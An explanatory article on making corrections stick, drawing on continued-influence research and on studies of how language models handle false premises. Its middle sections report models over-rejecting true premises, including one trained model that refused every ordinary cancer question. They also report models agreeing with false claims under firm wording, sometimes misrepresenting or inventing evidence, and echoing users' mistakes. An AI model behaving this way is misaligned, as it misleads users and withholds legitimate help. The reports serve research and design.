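# How AI assistants should correct users and themselves so that the correction lasts

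## Why a corrected claim can go on influencing people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often have to make corrections. A correction states that an earlier claim is false, and may also explain why or supply a replacement. Some corrections address a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into a question, as when a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is not. In other cases, the assistant has to correct a wrong answer it gave earlier in the conversation. A user may also say that the assistant is wrong before anyone has checked. The user may well be right, but if not, an assistant that gives way replaces a true answer with a false one.

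A user who accepts a correction may still be influenced by the original claim. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people who understood a correction, and could repeat it when asked, often went on drawing conclusions from the claim it withdrew. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect when the correction was clear and credible. Nearly all the evidence comes from people reading invented news reports, not from people talking to software, so applying it to assistants is an inference. It seems a fair one, because a user whose assistant has just withdrawn an answer has much the same mental work to do as a reader whose newspaper has retracted a story.

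### Belief, reliance and trust

Suppose an assistant tells a user that their program crashes because the computer runs short of memory, then later retracts this. If asked whether memory is the problem, the user says no, which is their stated belief. But they may still order more memory or blame the next crash on a memory shortage. This is reliance, which means using a claim to draw conclusions or make decisions, whether or not the person says they believe it. The user may also trust the assistant less, which is separate from both stated belief and reliance.

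A correction can improve one of these and damage another. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organisation retracted a story of its own or a third party cast doubt on it. The organisation's own retraction did more for the accuracy of people's beliefs than the third party's information did, but it also lowered trust in the organisation. (News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a summary by one of the partners in the research, puts the sample at 2,862 people.)

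Correcting other people's mistakes can reduce trust too. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants. Fact-checks reduced misperceptions about equally well in every format tested. But people who read political fact-checks trusted the news less than control groups did and thought the media more biased, especially when the fact-check refuted a claim that favored their own side. A developer who scored an assistant's corrections by users' trust alone would give lower scores to some that had worked.

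### The warehouse fire

A reading experiment by Johnson and Seifert, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, is the best-known demonstration that people can keep relying on a claim they no longer believe. Later work usually cites their 1994 journal article, but they had already presented the design and main result in a 1992 conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information*.

Sixty-four students read a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one message to a page, and could not turn back. In the fifth message, two of the three groups read that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. One of these groups read the correction on the next page, and the other read it in message 12. The third group, the control, read from the start that the closet was empty and never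 read about paint or gas.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Ten more required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any correction or contradiction.

A coder who did not know each student's group counted the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. Control students gave an average of 1.3 such answers, compared with 3.5 for students who had read the late retraction and 4.0 for those who had read the immediate one. The difference between the two retraction groups was not statistically significant. Forgetting does not explain the higher counts, because every student in the late group and 90.9% of the immediate group recalled the correction,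 and the pattern held when Johnson and Seifert excluded the few who did not.

Students in the immediate group, who read the retraction on the next page, seem to have gone back to the withdrawn claim and built new conclusions on it. They had had little chance to conclude anything before the retraction, because the features of the fire that paint and gas would explain came up only afterwards. The result was surprising because many researchers had thought of continued influence as an editing problem, in which people draw conclusions from a claim before they learn that it is false and afterwards cannot track them all down. Johnson and Seifert did not measure what the students had inferred before the retraction, so the editing explanation is still possible, though strained.

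Every student who read about the paint also read the retraction, so the experiment could not measure the retraction's effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993) measured it with 61 more students in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. Those who never saw a retraction made an average of 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas, and those who saw one made 3.40, again not a significant difference. The retraction had almost no effect, although 80% of the students who read it could recall it. Later experiments have usually found corrections more effective. According to the summary of the field in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction typically lowers reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never encountered the claim.

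Across all groups in the 1993 experiment, 64.5% of the students referred at least once to the paint and gas as if they had really been involved, yet only 13.1% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. These figures may overstate the gap between reliance and stated belief. An early message had quoted the fire captain as suspecting a short circuit, so a student could sensibly blame the wiring for starting the fire and the paint for making it worse. The comparison between how many students remembered the retraction and how little it changed their answers is firmer evidence.

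### A gap in the story, or a claim without its tag

Two explanations dominate the research, and they point to somewhat different remedies.

According to the model-updating account, people who follow an event build a mental model of its causes and effects. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explained the oily smoke, the explosions and the toxic fumes. The retraction, which says the closet was empty, removes that cause and leaves the effects unexplained. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) write in *Did he or didn't he?* that such gaps are uncomfortable, and that people may prefer a complete but incorrect model to a correct but incomplete one.

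If this is right, a good correction needs a factual alternative, meaning a true explanation to replace the false one. Johnson and Seifert tested this idea in a second experiment with 81 students, telling some of them that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums in the storage hall. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind.

| What the students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
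|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never retracted | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a plain retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain retraction again made hardly any difference. Adding an alternative cause brought inferences from the paint and gas most of the way down to the level of students who had never read about them. These students still remembered the claim, though, and mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as everyone else who had read about them. They were also less likely to recall the correction than students who got the plain retraction (75.0% against 95.2%), yet they relied less on the withdrawn claim. A user's ability to repeat a correction is therefore a poor guide to whether it worked.

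According to the retrieval-failure account, the problem arises later, when the person needs an answer. Both the claim and its correction are in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while the correction takes effort to recall. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes one form of this as retrieving the claim without the "false" tag that the correction attached to it. In the example of the crashing program, the person thinks of "memory" at the next crash but doesn't recall that this explanation was withdrawn.

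On this view, a good correction comes to mind whenever the claim does. It should name the claim it rejects, so that the two are stored together, and be memorable enough to compete with it. A correction such as "The closet was empty" leaves the reader to work out which earlier statement was wrong. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study of people reading invented news stories, offers some support for this view. Corrected claims kept some influence on the readers' judgments, but significantly less when the story explicitly reminded them of the original claim. The reminder also helped them recall both the claim and its retraction. However, the finding does not show which of the two accounts is right, because a reminder could equally work by making the conflict plain during reading, so that people revise their model immediately.

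Neither account excludes the other, and for a long time the evidence for each was indirect. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tried to observe the mental model itself. They gave 435 people an invented report about a waterworks that had stopped drawing water from a river full of dead fish. One man accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping toxic waste, and later in the report another man said there was no evidence for this. Each man was described as either a journalist, with an example of his accurate reporting, or a blogger, with an example of his misleading people. Half the participants learned this just before reading the man's statement, and the other half only after reading it and answering nine questions about what they thought was going on and what would happen next. All participants answered those questions after the accusation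 and again after the retraction, so the answers measured the model before and after the update. The final test of agreement with the accusation came 45 minutes later.

For participants who knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser increased the accusation's lasting influence and a credible retractor reduced it by about the same amount. For those who learned about the sources afterwards, credibility had no detectable effect. This is hard to explain by retrieval alone, because these participants also had the information well before the final test and could have used it then. In both groups, participants whose mental model retained more of the accusation after the retraction agreed more with the accusation at the end.

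The experiment used only one story, and its questions about the model overlap somewhat with the final test, as Hey and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, so the results explain why the accusation influenced some people more than others, but don't compare them with people who never read it. Unexpectedly, among participants who knew the sources in advance, the model they had formed before the retraction predicted their final agreement about as well as the updated one. Hey and colleagues suggest that the retraction added a newer model beside the old one instead of overwriting it, leaving both available later. If so, the accusation's continued influence depends both on how people update their model and on which version they later retrieve.

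The timing result may be the most useful part of this work for an assistant. If what people know about a source affects them mainly while they are taking in its statement, then an assistant should include the grounds for a correction, such as a document it has checked or a calculation it has rerun, in the correction itself. Giving them only after the user objects may be too late to help much.

More recently, some researchers have questioned whether memory is the problem at all. *To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 participants, found that people frequently relied on a claim they recognised as misleading. Asked why, they cited its relevance and how much it explained. This seems plausible for the warehouse fire too. A student asked what could have caused the explosions may offer the gas cylinders as the least bad answer if they know of nothing else in the building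 that explodes. The practical advice hardly changes, since a better explanation removes the reason to use the bad one. On this diagnosis, though, repeating "that was false" to someone who already knows it will achieve little.

### How large the effect is

The warehouse fire is a strong case because the paint and gas explained so much of the story, and the average effect across studies is far smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, correction did not entirely remove the influence of a false claim. The remaining effect was a correlation of r = –.05, where zero would mean that correction had removed the influence. This is equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. The p-value was .045, just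 under the conventional threshold of .05. The small average is not fully reassuring, because Walter and Tukachinsky also identified conditions under which corrections work better or worse, and several of these apply directly to assistants.

Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. This agrees with Freitag and colleagues' findings on news organisations, although retractions reduced trust in those organisations. It suggests that an assistant should admit its mistake rather than leave the user to find the truth elsewhere. Corrections also worked better when they were coherent, which fits the model-updating account, and when they fitted the audience's worldview, which an assistant cannot ensure without distorting the facts.

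Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim from a credible source. The mistakes of an assistant that a user trusts are therefore harder to correct. Corrections also worked less well when people had met the claim several times beforehand, which happens easily in a long conversation because an assistant may repeat an early mistake in later replies that build on it.

Corrections were also weaker when more time passed between the claim and the correction. (This is separate from fading, in which a corrected belief partly returns after the correction.) In the warehouse experiment, an immediate retraction worked no better than a late one, but the late one came only six pages later in a booklet that students read in a single sitting, so the result is weak evidence about longer delays. The pooled result is the better guide, and it is a reason for an assistant to correct an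 error as soon as it notices one. Given the warehouse result, though, the assistant shouldn't expect speed alone to be enough.

The effect is also less reliable when the corrected claim isn't part of a story about what caused an event. In three experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues asked people to form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, such as that he liked to sing in the car, but one was damning, such as that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. For some participants, a later statement retracted the damning one. The retracted statement still influenced people's impressions of John in one experiment, but people fully discounted it in the other two.

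Mickelberg and colleagues anticipated that a retracted claim about a person might lose its influence because it explained nothing else, so removing it left no gap. They therefore included a further statement that fitted the accusation, such as that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. Even so, the accusation continued to influence people after its retraction in only one of three attempts. Earlier studies of retracted claims about people are similarly divided. One found that a false allegation about a politician's donors still influenced participants after correction, but only when the politician belonged to the party they opposed. An assistant that has wrongly accused a named person of misconduct cannot count on a plain retraction to clear that person in the user's mind, but it has less reason to expect failure than when it retracts a claim about what caused a fire or a crash.

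## Deciding whether a user's premise needs correcting

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which claim to withdraw. An assistant reading a user's question has to decide for itself whether anything needs correcting. It has to find the assumption in the question, then judge whether it is false and whether that matters for what the user is trying to do. It can then correct the assumption, ask about it, or answer the question and add a note.

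Suppose a user believes that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, when it is actually west. If the user asks how old the Sphinx is, the mistake doesn't affect the answer, so the assistant can give the age and briefly mention the location. If the user wants a hotel on the east bank so that they can walk to the Sphinx, a list of east-bank hotels will leave them on the wrong side of the river, so the assistant should correct the mistake before doing anything else.

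### How often models miss false premises

The Sphinx example comes from Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each with a known verdict, and put every claim to a set of language models in five ways: asking neutrally whether it was true, mentioning having heard it, calling it widely accepted and asking for evidence, requesting an article confirming it, and demanding a report confirming it. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or took no side. Its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 397 replies.

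Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they reply, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five wordings and including replies that took no side. The same models with less reasoning, or none, had an overall accuracy 2 to 11 percentage points lower, so reasoning helped only modestly, and the wording mattered more. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model challenged with reasoning on.

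| Model | Neutral question | "Widely accepted", asks for evidence | Demands a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 |

Ignorance can't explain the drop from left to right, because the claims are the same in every column. Part of the drop may come from the task, since a model could take a demand for a confirming report as a request for one-sided writing. But the share of claims the models challenged also fell by 8 to 15 percentage points when the user only called the claim widely accepted and asked for evidence. Firm wording raised agreement with true claims too, so the models became more agreeable whether or not the user was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, confirmed 80.3% of true claims when asked neutrally and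 91.4% when told to write a report.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it, and in about 12% it invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. Since the models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, an easy improvement may be to share that doubt with the user. However, the sample contained only failures, so doubt may be just as common in the reasoning behind good replies.

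These miss rates probably overstate how often the same models would miss an everyday mistake, because four-fifths of the claims came from a game in which players write statements designed to fool other people. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Newer models can still do badly on a hard subject. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, a medical benchmark whose questions were generated by a language model from common myths about cancer and verified by physicians. Given 100 questions with a false premise and no special instructions, the model ignored or reinforced the premise in 69 and fully corrected it in 29. By comparison, it fully corrected 70% of false premises in questions from a Reddit forum, and corrected 76% in synthetic questions such as what year Anne Frank gave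 birth to Goethe. Developers therefore can't assume that an assistant that spots absurd premises will also spot a plausible medical one.

### Why catching more can make an assistant worse

One remedy is to have the assistant check every premise before it answers. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and also measured the effect on ordinary questions, whose premises are true. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth when it was given no supporting documents.

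| Method | False premises clearly corrected | Ordinary questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| List the premises, fact-check each one, then answer | 57% | 68% |
| Decide first whether the question contains a false premise | 92% | 5% |
| Instructions tuned on false-premise questions only | 97% | 25% |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 97% |

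The method that first decides whether there is a false premise would be unusable in practice because it treated nearly every ordinary question as mistaken, even though its results in the middle column look excellent. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across almost all the models and question sets they tried. The exact figures for cancer deserve some caution, since Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies, and the comparison of its grades with human ones left out the cancer questions because they required expertise.

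Fact-checking was the weak point. Wang and colleagues tested it separately by giving the models premises that people had already written out, so the models could not fail by missing the premise. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled 93 of 100 false premises about cancer as false, but only 38 of 116 true ones as true. Its success with the false premises therefore means little, because a checker that always answered "false" would have caught all 100.

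Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they cannot prove. More evidence did not solve this problem on the cancer questions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 36 of the 116 true premises with web search and 29 when given all the available documents. Without documents, turning on reasoning reduced the number accepted from 38 to 25. The checker did far better on simple facts about well-known people and places, accepting 76% of true premises with web search.

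The instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they required a one-word answer of "true" or "false", with no option for "can't tell". An assistant should keep that third verdict available, and treat finding no support for a premise differently from finding a source that contradicts it. Whether a third verdict would fix the checkers is untested here, but an assistant needs one to decide whether to correct the user or ask a question.

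Training can make the problem worse. After Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on a mixture of questions with true and false premises, it rejected all 100 ordinary cancer questions. The model may have learned to reject any question about cancer, because every cancer question in its training data had a false premise, while the questions with true premises came from a general science test.

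When an assistant looks up a premise, it also risks relying on a source that is wrong. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note that a "verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. In seven of them, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right. Most of the models were less swayed when the same wrong answer came from a user claiming to be an expert. A model trained not to defer to users may therefore still defer to web pages.

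The note contained only a label and no evidence. An assistant that gives such labels the same weight could "correct" a user who was right. It should check what a source shows and, if the premise matters, whether an independent source agrees.

### A base-rate example

How much these false rejections matter depends on how common false premises are. Many benchmarks hide the problem because most or all of their questions contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues checked 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%.

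In an invented case with a lower rate of false premises, an assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a false premise. It catches 80% of these, making 40 right corrections. It also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 950 premises, making about 48 wrong corrections. More than half of its corrections are therefore wrong, even though it judges most true premises and most false ones correctly.

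The share of the assistant's corrections that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of questions with a false premise, *h* is the share of those that the assistant catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary questions that it wrongly rejects. The next table shows the result for different values.

| False premises per 1,000 questions | Caught | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected | Right corrections | False corrections | Share of corrections that are right |
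|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 60% | 1% | 30 | 10 | 76% |
| 130 | 80% | 5% | 104 | 44 | 71% |
| 250 | 80% | 5% | 200 | 38 | 84% |

Catching every false premise raises the share of corrections that are right only from 46% to 51%. Cutting wrong rejections from 5% to 1% of true premises raises it to 81%, or to 76% if the assistant then catches only 60% of false premises. When false premises are rare, a developer who wants users to be able to rely on corrections should first reduce wrong rejections.

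The base rate of false premises matters as much. At 50 false premises per 1,000, most of the assistant's corrections are wrong. At WildChat's rate of about 130, the same assistant is right in 71% of its corrections, and at 250, roughly the rate in the Reddit questions, it is right in 84%. An assistant that answers patients may meet more false premises than one that helps programmers, so the same checker could be worth having in one product and not in the other.

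A false correction and a missed one may do different amounts of harm, so counting corrections is not enough to decide whether to make them. In the original example, the 40 right corrections outweigh the 48 false ones if each right correction does more than 1.2 times as much good as a false one does harm. That is plausible for a question about drug doses but not for trivia.

Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation with their measured results. They scored replies from 1 to 5, weighted the scores on the assumption that 13% of questions have a false premise, and concluded that answering directly was the best method. However, the published scores for Gemini 3 Flash on cancer questions show a near tie. Averaged over the different amounts of evidence supplied, answering directly and using instructions tuned on both kinds of question both come to about 4.65. The tuned instructions would score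 higher if more than about 13% of questions had a false premise. Wang and colleagues expect a higher rate in medicine, where users often lack expertise, so a medical assistant might do better with the tuned instructions. The other checking methods in the table would need a much higher rate to score higher than answering directly.

### What silence costs

A direct answer avoids false corrections, but it can repeat users' mistakes to them as advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, observed this with 60 people who had little chatbot experience. The participants ranked items by usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with expert rankings that GPT-4o did not have.

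Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that the experts had left out. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations, so the assistant tended to give worse advice to the users who most needed an independent opinion.

The final rankings also scored an estimated 0.09 lower when the assistant repeated all of a participant's wrong items than when it repeated none, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the experts. The advice itself scored 0.39 lower, but that drop is less informative because it is partly a matter of definition, since advice that repeats wrong items must contain them.

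The study doesn't prove that the users' errors caused the assistant's. GPT-4o may overrate the same items that laypeople do, in which case it would have recommended them without seeing a participant's ranking. Comparing its advice with recommendations it made before seeing the ranking would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the assistant didn't correct the mistake, and the user came away with a second opinion that seemed to confirm it. In Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled results, false claims were harder to correct when they had been repeated or came from a credible source.

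Koyuturk and colleagues also tested whether training users would help. Halfway through, all participants watched a video about how chatbots tend to agree with people. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. The specialised training made the assistant much less likely than the general tips did to put a wrong item in the exact position the user had given it, but made no detectable difference to how many wrong items the assistant repeated. The assistant therefore still has to check users' assumptions, even when they have been taught to ask better questions.

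### Correct, ask, or answer with a note

Whether a doubtful premise is worth questioning depends on how likely it is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that the premise is false, *M* the harm from leaving a false premise alone, and *C* the harm from questioning a true one, questioning it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missing a false premise would do nine times as much harm as questioning a true one, the threshold is 10%.

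An assistant may have reason to question a premise without having enough evidence to call it false. Suppose a user says that two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant sees a 10% chance that this is false. A question or a warning may be justified, but a flat correction at that level of doubt would be wrong nine times in ten. The assistant should reject the statement only if it has good evidence against it.

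OpenAI's published norms support the same conclusion. Its Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A false premise often creates such a situation, because the user doesn't know that it needs attention. Two of the revised Spec's five core values bear directly on whether to correct it. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Silently building an answer on a premise that the model knows to be false would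 fit badly with both.

The Spec also limits how far the assistant may go. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI asks its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate, but not to treat a prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may later regret. Extended to factual mistakes, the passage suggests that the assistant should tell the hotel guest where the Sphinx is and offer hotels on the west bank, but should not switch the search there without telling the guest. The guest may have other reasons for wanting the east bank.

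Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do when the choice is difficult. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Publishing a norm also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

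An outright correction is appropriate when the evidence against the premise is strong and the user's purpose depends on that premise. The hotel request meets both conditions. The correction belongs at the start of the reply because the rest depends on which bank the user needs.

When the truth of a premise depends on something the user knows and the assistant doesn't, the assistant should ask about it before accepting or disputing the premise. Suppose a user asks how to respond to a rent increase that they call illegal. The increase may be illegal in one city and lawful in another, so the assistant should first ask where the user lives. Asking delays the answer, and the user may find the question tiresome, so the assistant should ask only if the reply would change its advice.

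If the assistant can give a useful answer whether or not the premise is true, it can answer and add a note. The note can correct a minor error, as with the user who asked about the age of the Sphinx. It can also state an unverified assumption, for example that a list of train times holds only if the user is travelling on a weekday. A note like this does little harm if the premise turns out to be true, so the assistant needs less doubt to add one than to correct the user.

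Sometimes the user's purpose makes a correction unnecessary. A novelist who asks for a description of the Sphinx on the east bank of the Nile has not made a mistake if the river has changed course in the story. If the description is for a school report, the assistant has reason to correct the location, even if the user asked only for help with the prose.

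## Wording the correction

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cured their flu last year and asks which one to request from the doctor now. The premise is false, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act only on bacteria, and the request makes no sense without it. The assistant therefore has good reason to correct the premise outright. The shortest way is a bare denial:

> Antibiotics don't cure flu.

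This is true, but the user remembers taking the tablets and getting better, and the denial doesn't explain that. They also still don't know what to do about this year's flu. The assistant could add why antibiotics don't work, what probably happened last year and what to do this year. Each addition gives the user more to read, though, and experiments support some of them more strongly than others.

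### Saying that the claim is false

If an assistant replies only that flu is a viral illness, it leaves out the claim it is rejecting, as "The closet was empty" does in the warehouse story. A user who doesn't know how antibiotics work may agree and still ask for them.

Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, describe an earlier experiment in which psychology students read that someone had deliberately started a wildfire. One retraction mentioned the report of arson, said the authorities had ruled it out and gave lightning as the cause. Another said only that lightning had started the fire. The retraction that mentioned arson worked better, although both supplied the true cause.

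Challenger and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the advantage is small outside invented news stories. They showed 1,291 UK adults posters about 11 COVID-19 myths, such as that vaccination was mandatory. Some posters gave only the fact, some gave the fact and then the myth, and others asked a question and answered it. All three kinds lowered agreement with the myths, immediately and at least six days later, and were about equally effective overall. The fact-only posters did somewhat worse at first on myths that people had strongly believed, but the difference was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

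An assistant that knows a claim is false should say so plainly. *Beyond Belief Correction* (Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which flagging claims as "rated false" worked better than general references to disputed claims. The assistant should reserve "some experts question this" for claims that experts dispute.

### Explaining why it is false

Corrections that give a reason usually work better than plain retractions. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections are most effective when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews earlier experiments and reaches a similar conclusion, adding that long explanations seem to work better than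 single sentences.

Much of the case for detail comes from *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The samples came from only 20 experiments in eight research reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, so a few research teams' methods may have shaped the results. Chan and colleagues estimated that false claims shifted people's beliefs and attitudes by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, that corrections shifted them by 1.14 to 1.33, and that the influence remaining after correction was 0.75 to 1.06. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that some influence usually remains, but their estimate was far smaller, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

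In Chan and colleagues' data, more detailed corrections were associated with a larger correction effect but also, surprisingly, with more persistence of the false claim. Simple arithmetic gives reason to doubt that detail both helps and harms.

Suppose people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 10. Those who never saw the claim average 2, those who saw it without a correction average 8, and those who saw it with a correction average 5. The claim raised belief by 6 points, of which the correction removed 3 and left 3. For any one claim, the part removed and the part left add up to the original effect, so a correction that removes more leaves less. If detailed corrections went with both more belief removed and more belief left, the claims they addressed may have had larger effects to begin with. Researchers who wrote a rich and convincing false story may also have written a long correction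 for it.

Alternatively, the two correlations may come from different experiments, because measuring how much a correction reduces a false belief and measuring how much of the belief remains require different comparison groups. Either way, the correlations can't show whether adding detail to a given correction makes the false belief persist or helps the correction work. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive either a brief or a detailed correction of the same claim.

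In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) varied the depth of explanation and the firmness of wording in corrections of false stories on social media. Neither made much difference to how people responded. The experiment looked only at immediate responses, so it doesn't show whether a fuller explanation helps later. For now, the evidence favors giving the main reason without adding detail for its own sake.

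Chan and colleagues also found that corrections worked less well, and false claims persisted more, when people had come up with reasons supporting the false claim. This is again a correlation across experiments, but here the two results are consistent, because a weaker correction leaves more of the false belief in place. An assistant should therefore be wary of asking, "Why do you think the antibiotics cured you?" If it needs to know more, it can ask whether the doctor diagnosed anything besides flu. The answer could change the advice, and the question doesn't prompt the user to come up with reasons for the mistaken belief.

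A dispute about scientific claims centers on the same distinction between what a correction removes and what it leaves. In a later meta-analysis of 75 studies of science misinformation, two of the 2017 researchers found that corrections had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined two different kinds of effect. In the invented example, scoring the 3 points removed as a success and the 3 points left as a failure gives an average of zero, even though the correction halved the claim's influence.

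Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the effect of correction in the science studies at 0.39. That is a useful effect, but only about a third as large as the one in the 2017 analysis. An assistant correcting a belief about medicine should probably expect an effect closer to 0.39.

### Supplying a factual alternative

A correction can show that a claim is false without explaining what the claim seemed to explain. If a user thinks antibiotics cured their flu, learning that flu is viral explains why the antibiotics couldn't have worked, but not why the user got better. A factual alternative has to account for the recovery.

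Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment showed how much an alternative cause can help, and pooled results also support offering one. A meta-analysis reported by PsyPost (2018) found that coherent alternative explanations worked better than rating the accuracy of statements or stressing a source's credentials. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which is usually hard to change.

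*Effective mitigation* recommends an alternative that explains as much as the false claim did and is about as complex. Keeping whatever the user got right also helps. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) corrected the belief that alcohol promotes sleep with a text of about 65 words, which explained that alcohol may help people fall asleep but disturbs their sleep later in the night. A reader who has dozed off quickly after a drink can accept this without denying their own experience. The antibiotics user is in a similar position, because they did take the tablets and recover.

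The assistant can't be certain why the user recovered. The illness may have been flu that cleared up by itself, or a bacterial infection that the user mistook for flu. But an alternative explanation can help even when it is uncertain. The one in the warehouse experiment consisted only of signs of arson, not a confirmed finding. The assistant can therefore say what probably happened, as long as it says "probably". If it has no plausible explanation, it should admit that the cause is unknown, because an invented explanation would replace one false belief with another.

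### Naming the conclusions that fall with the claim

People draw conclusions from a false claim and can keep believing them after the claim is corrected. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 Americans a news article about an invented fraud, then gave half of them a correction. The correction weakened belief in the fraud more than it weakened the inferences readers had drawn about the subject's personality and likely behavior. A second experiment with 429 Dutch adults found the same pattern across several forms of correction.

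Van Huijstee and colleagues' explanation is that correcting the evidence removes a reason for the conclusion but often doesn't logically address the conclusion itself. Someone who has decided that a businessman is dishonest can accept that he didn't commit this particular fraud and still think he is dishonest.

Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), discusses this finding alongside several others on attitudes and intentions. Van Huijstee argues that studies measuring only belief in the false claim have probably overestimated how well corrections work. Explanatory corrections were the most promising kind, but even they were better at reducing belief in a claim than at repairing the negative attitudes it had produced.

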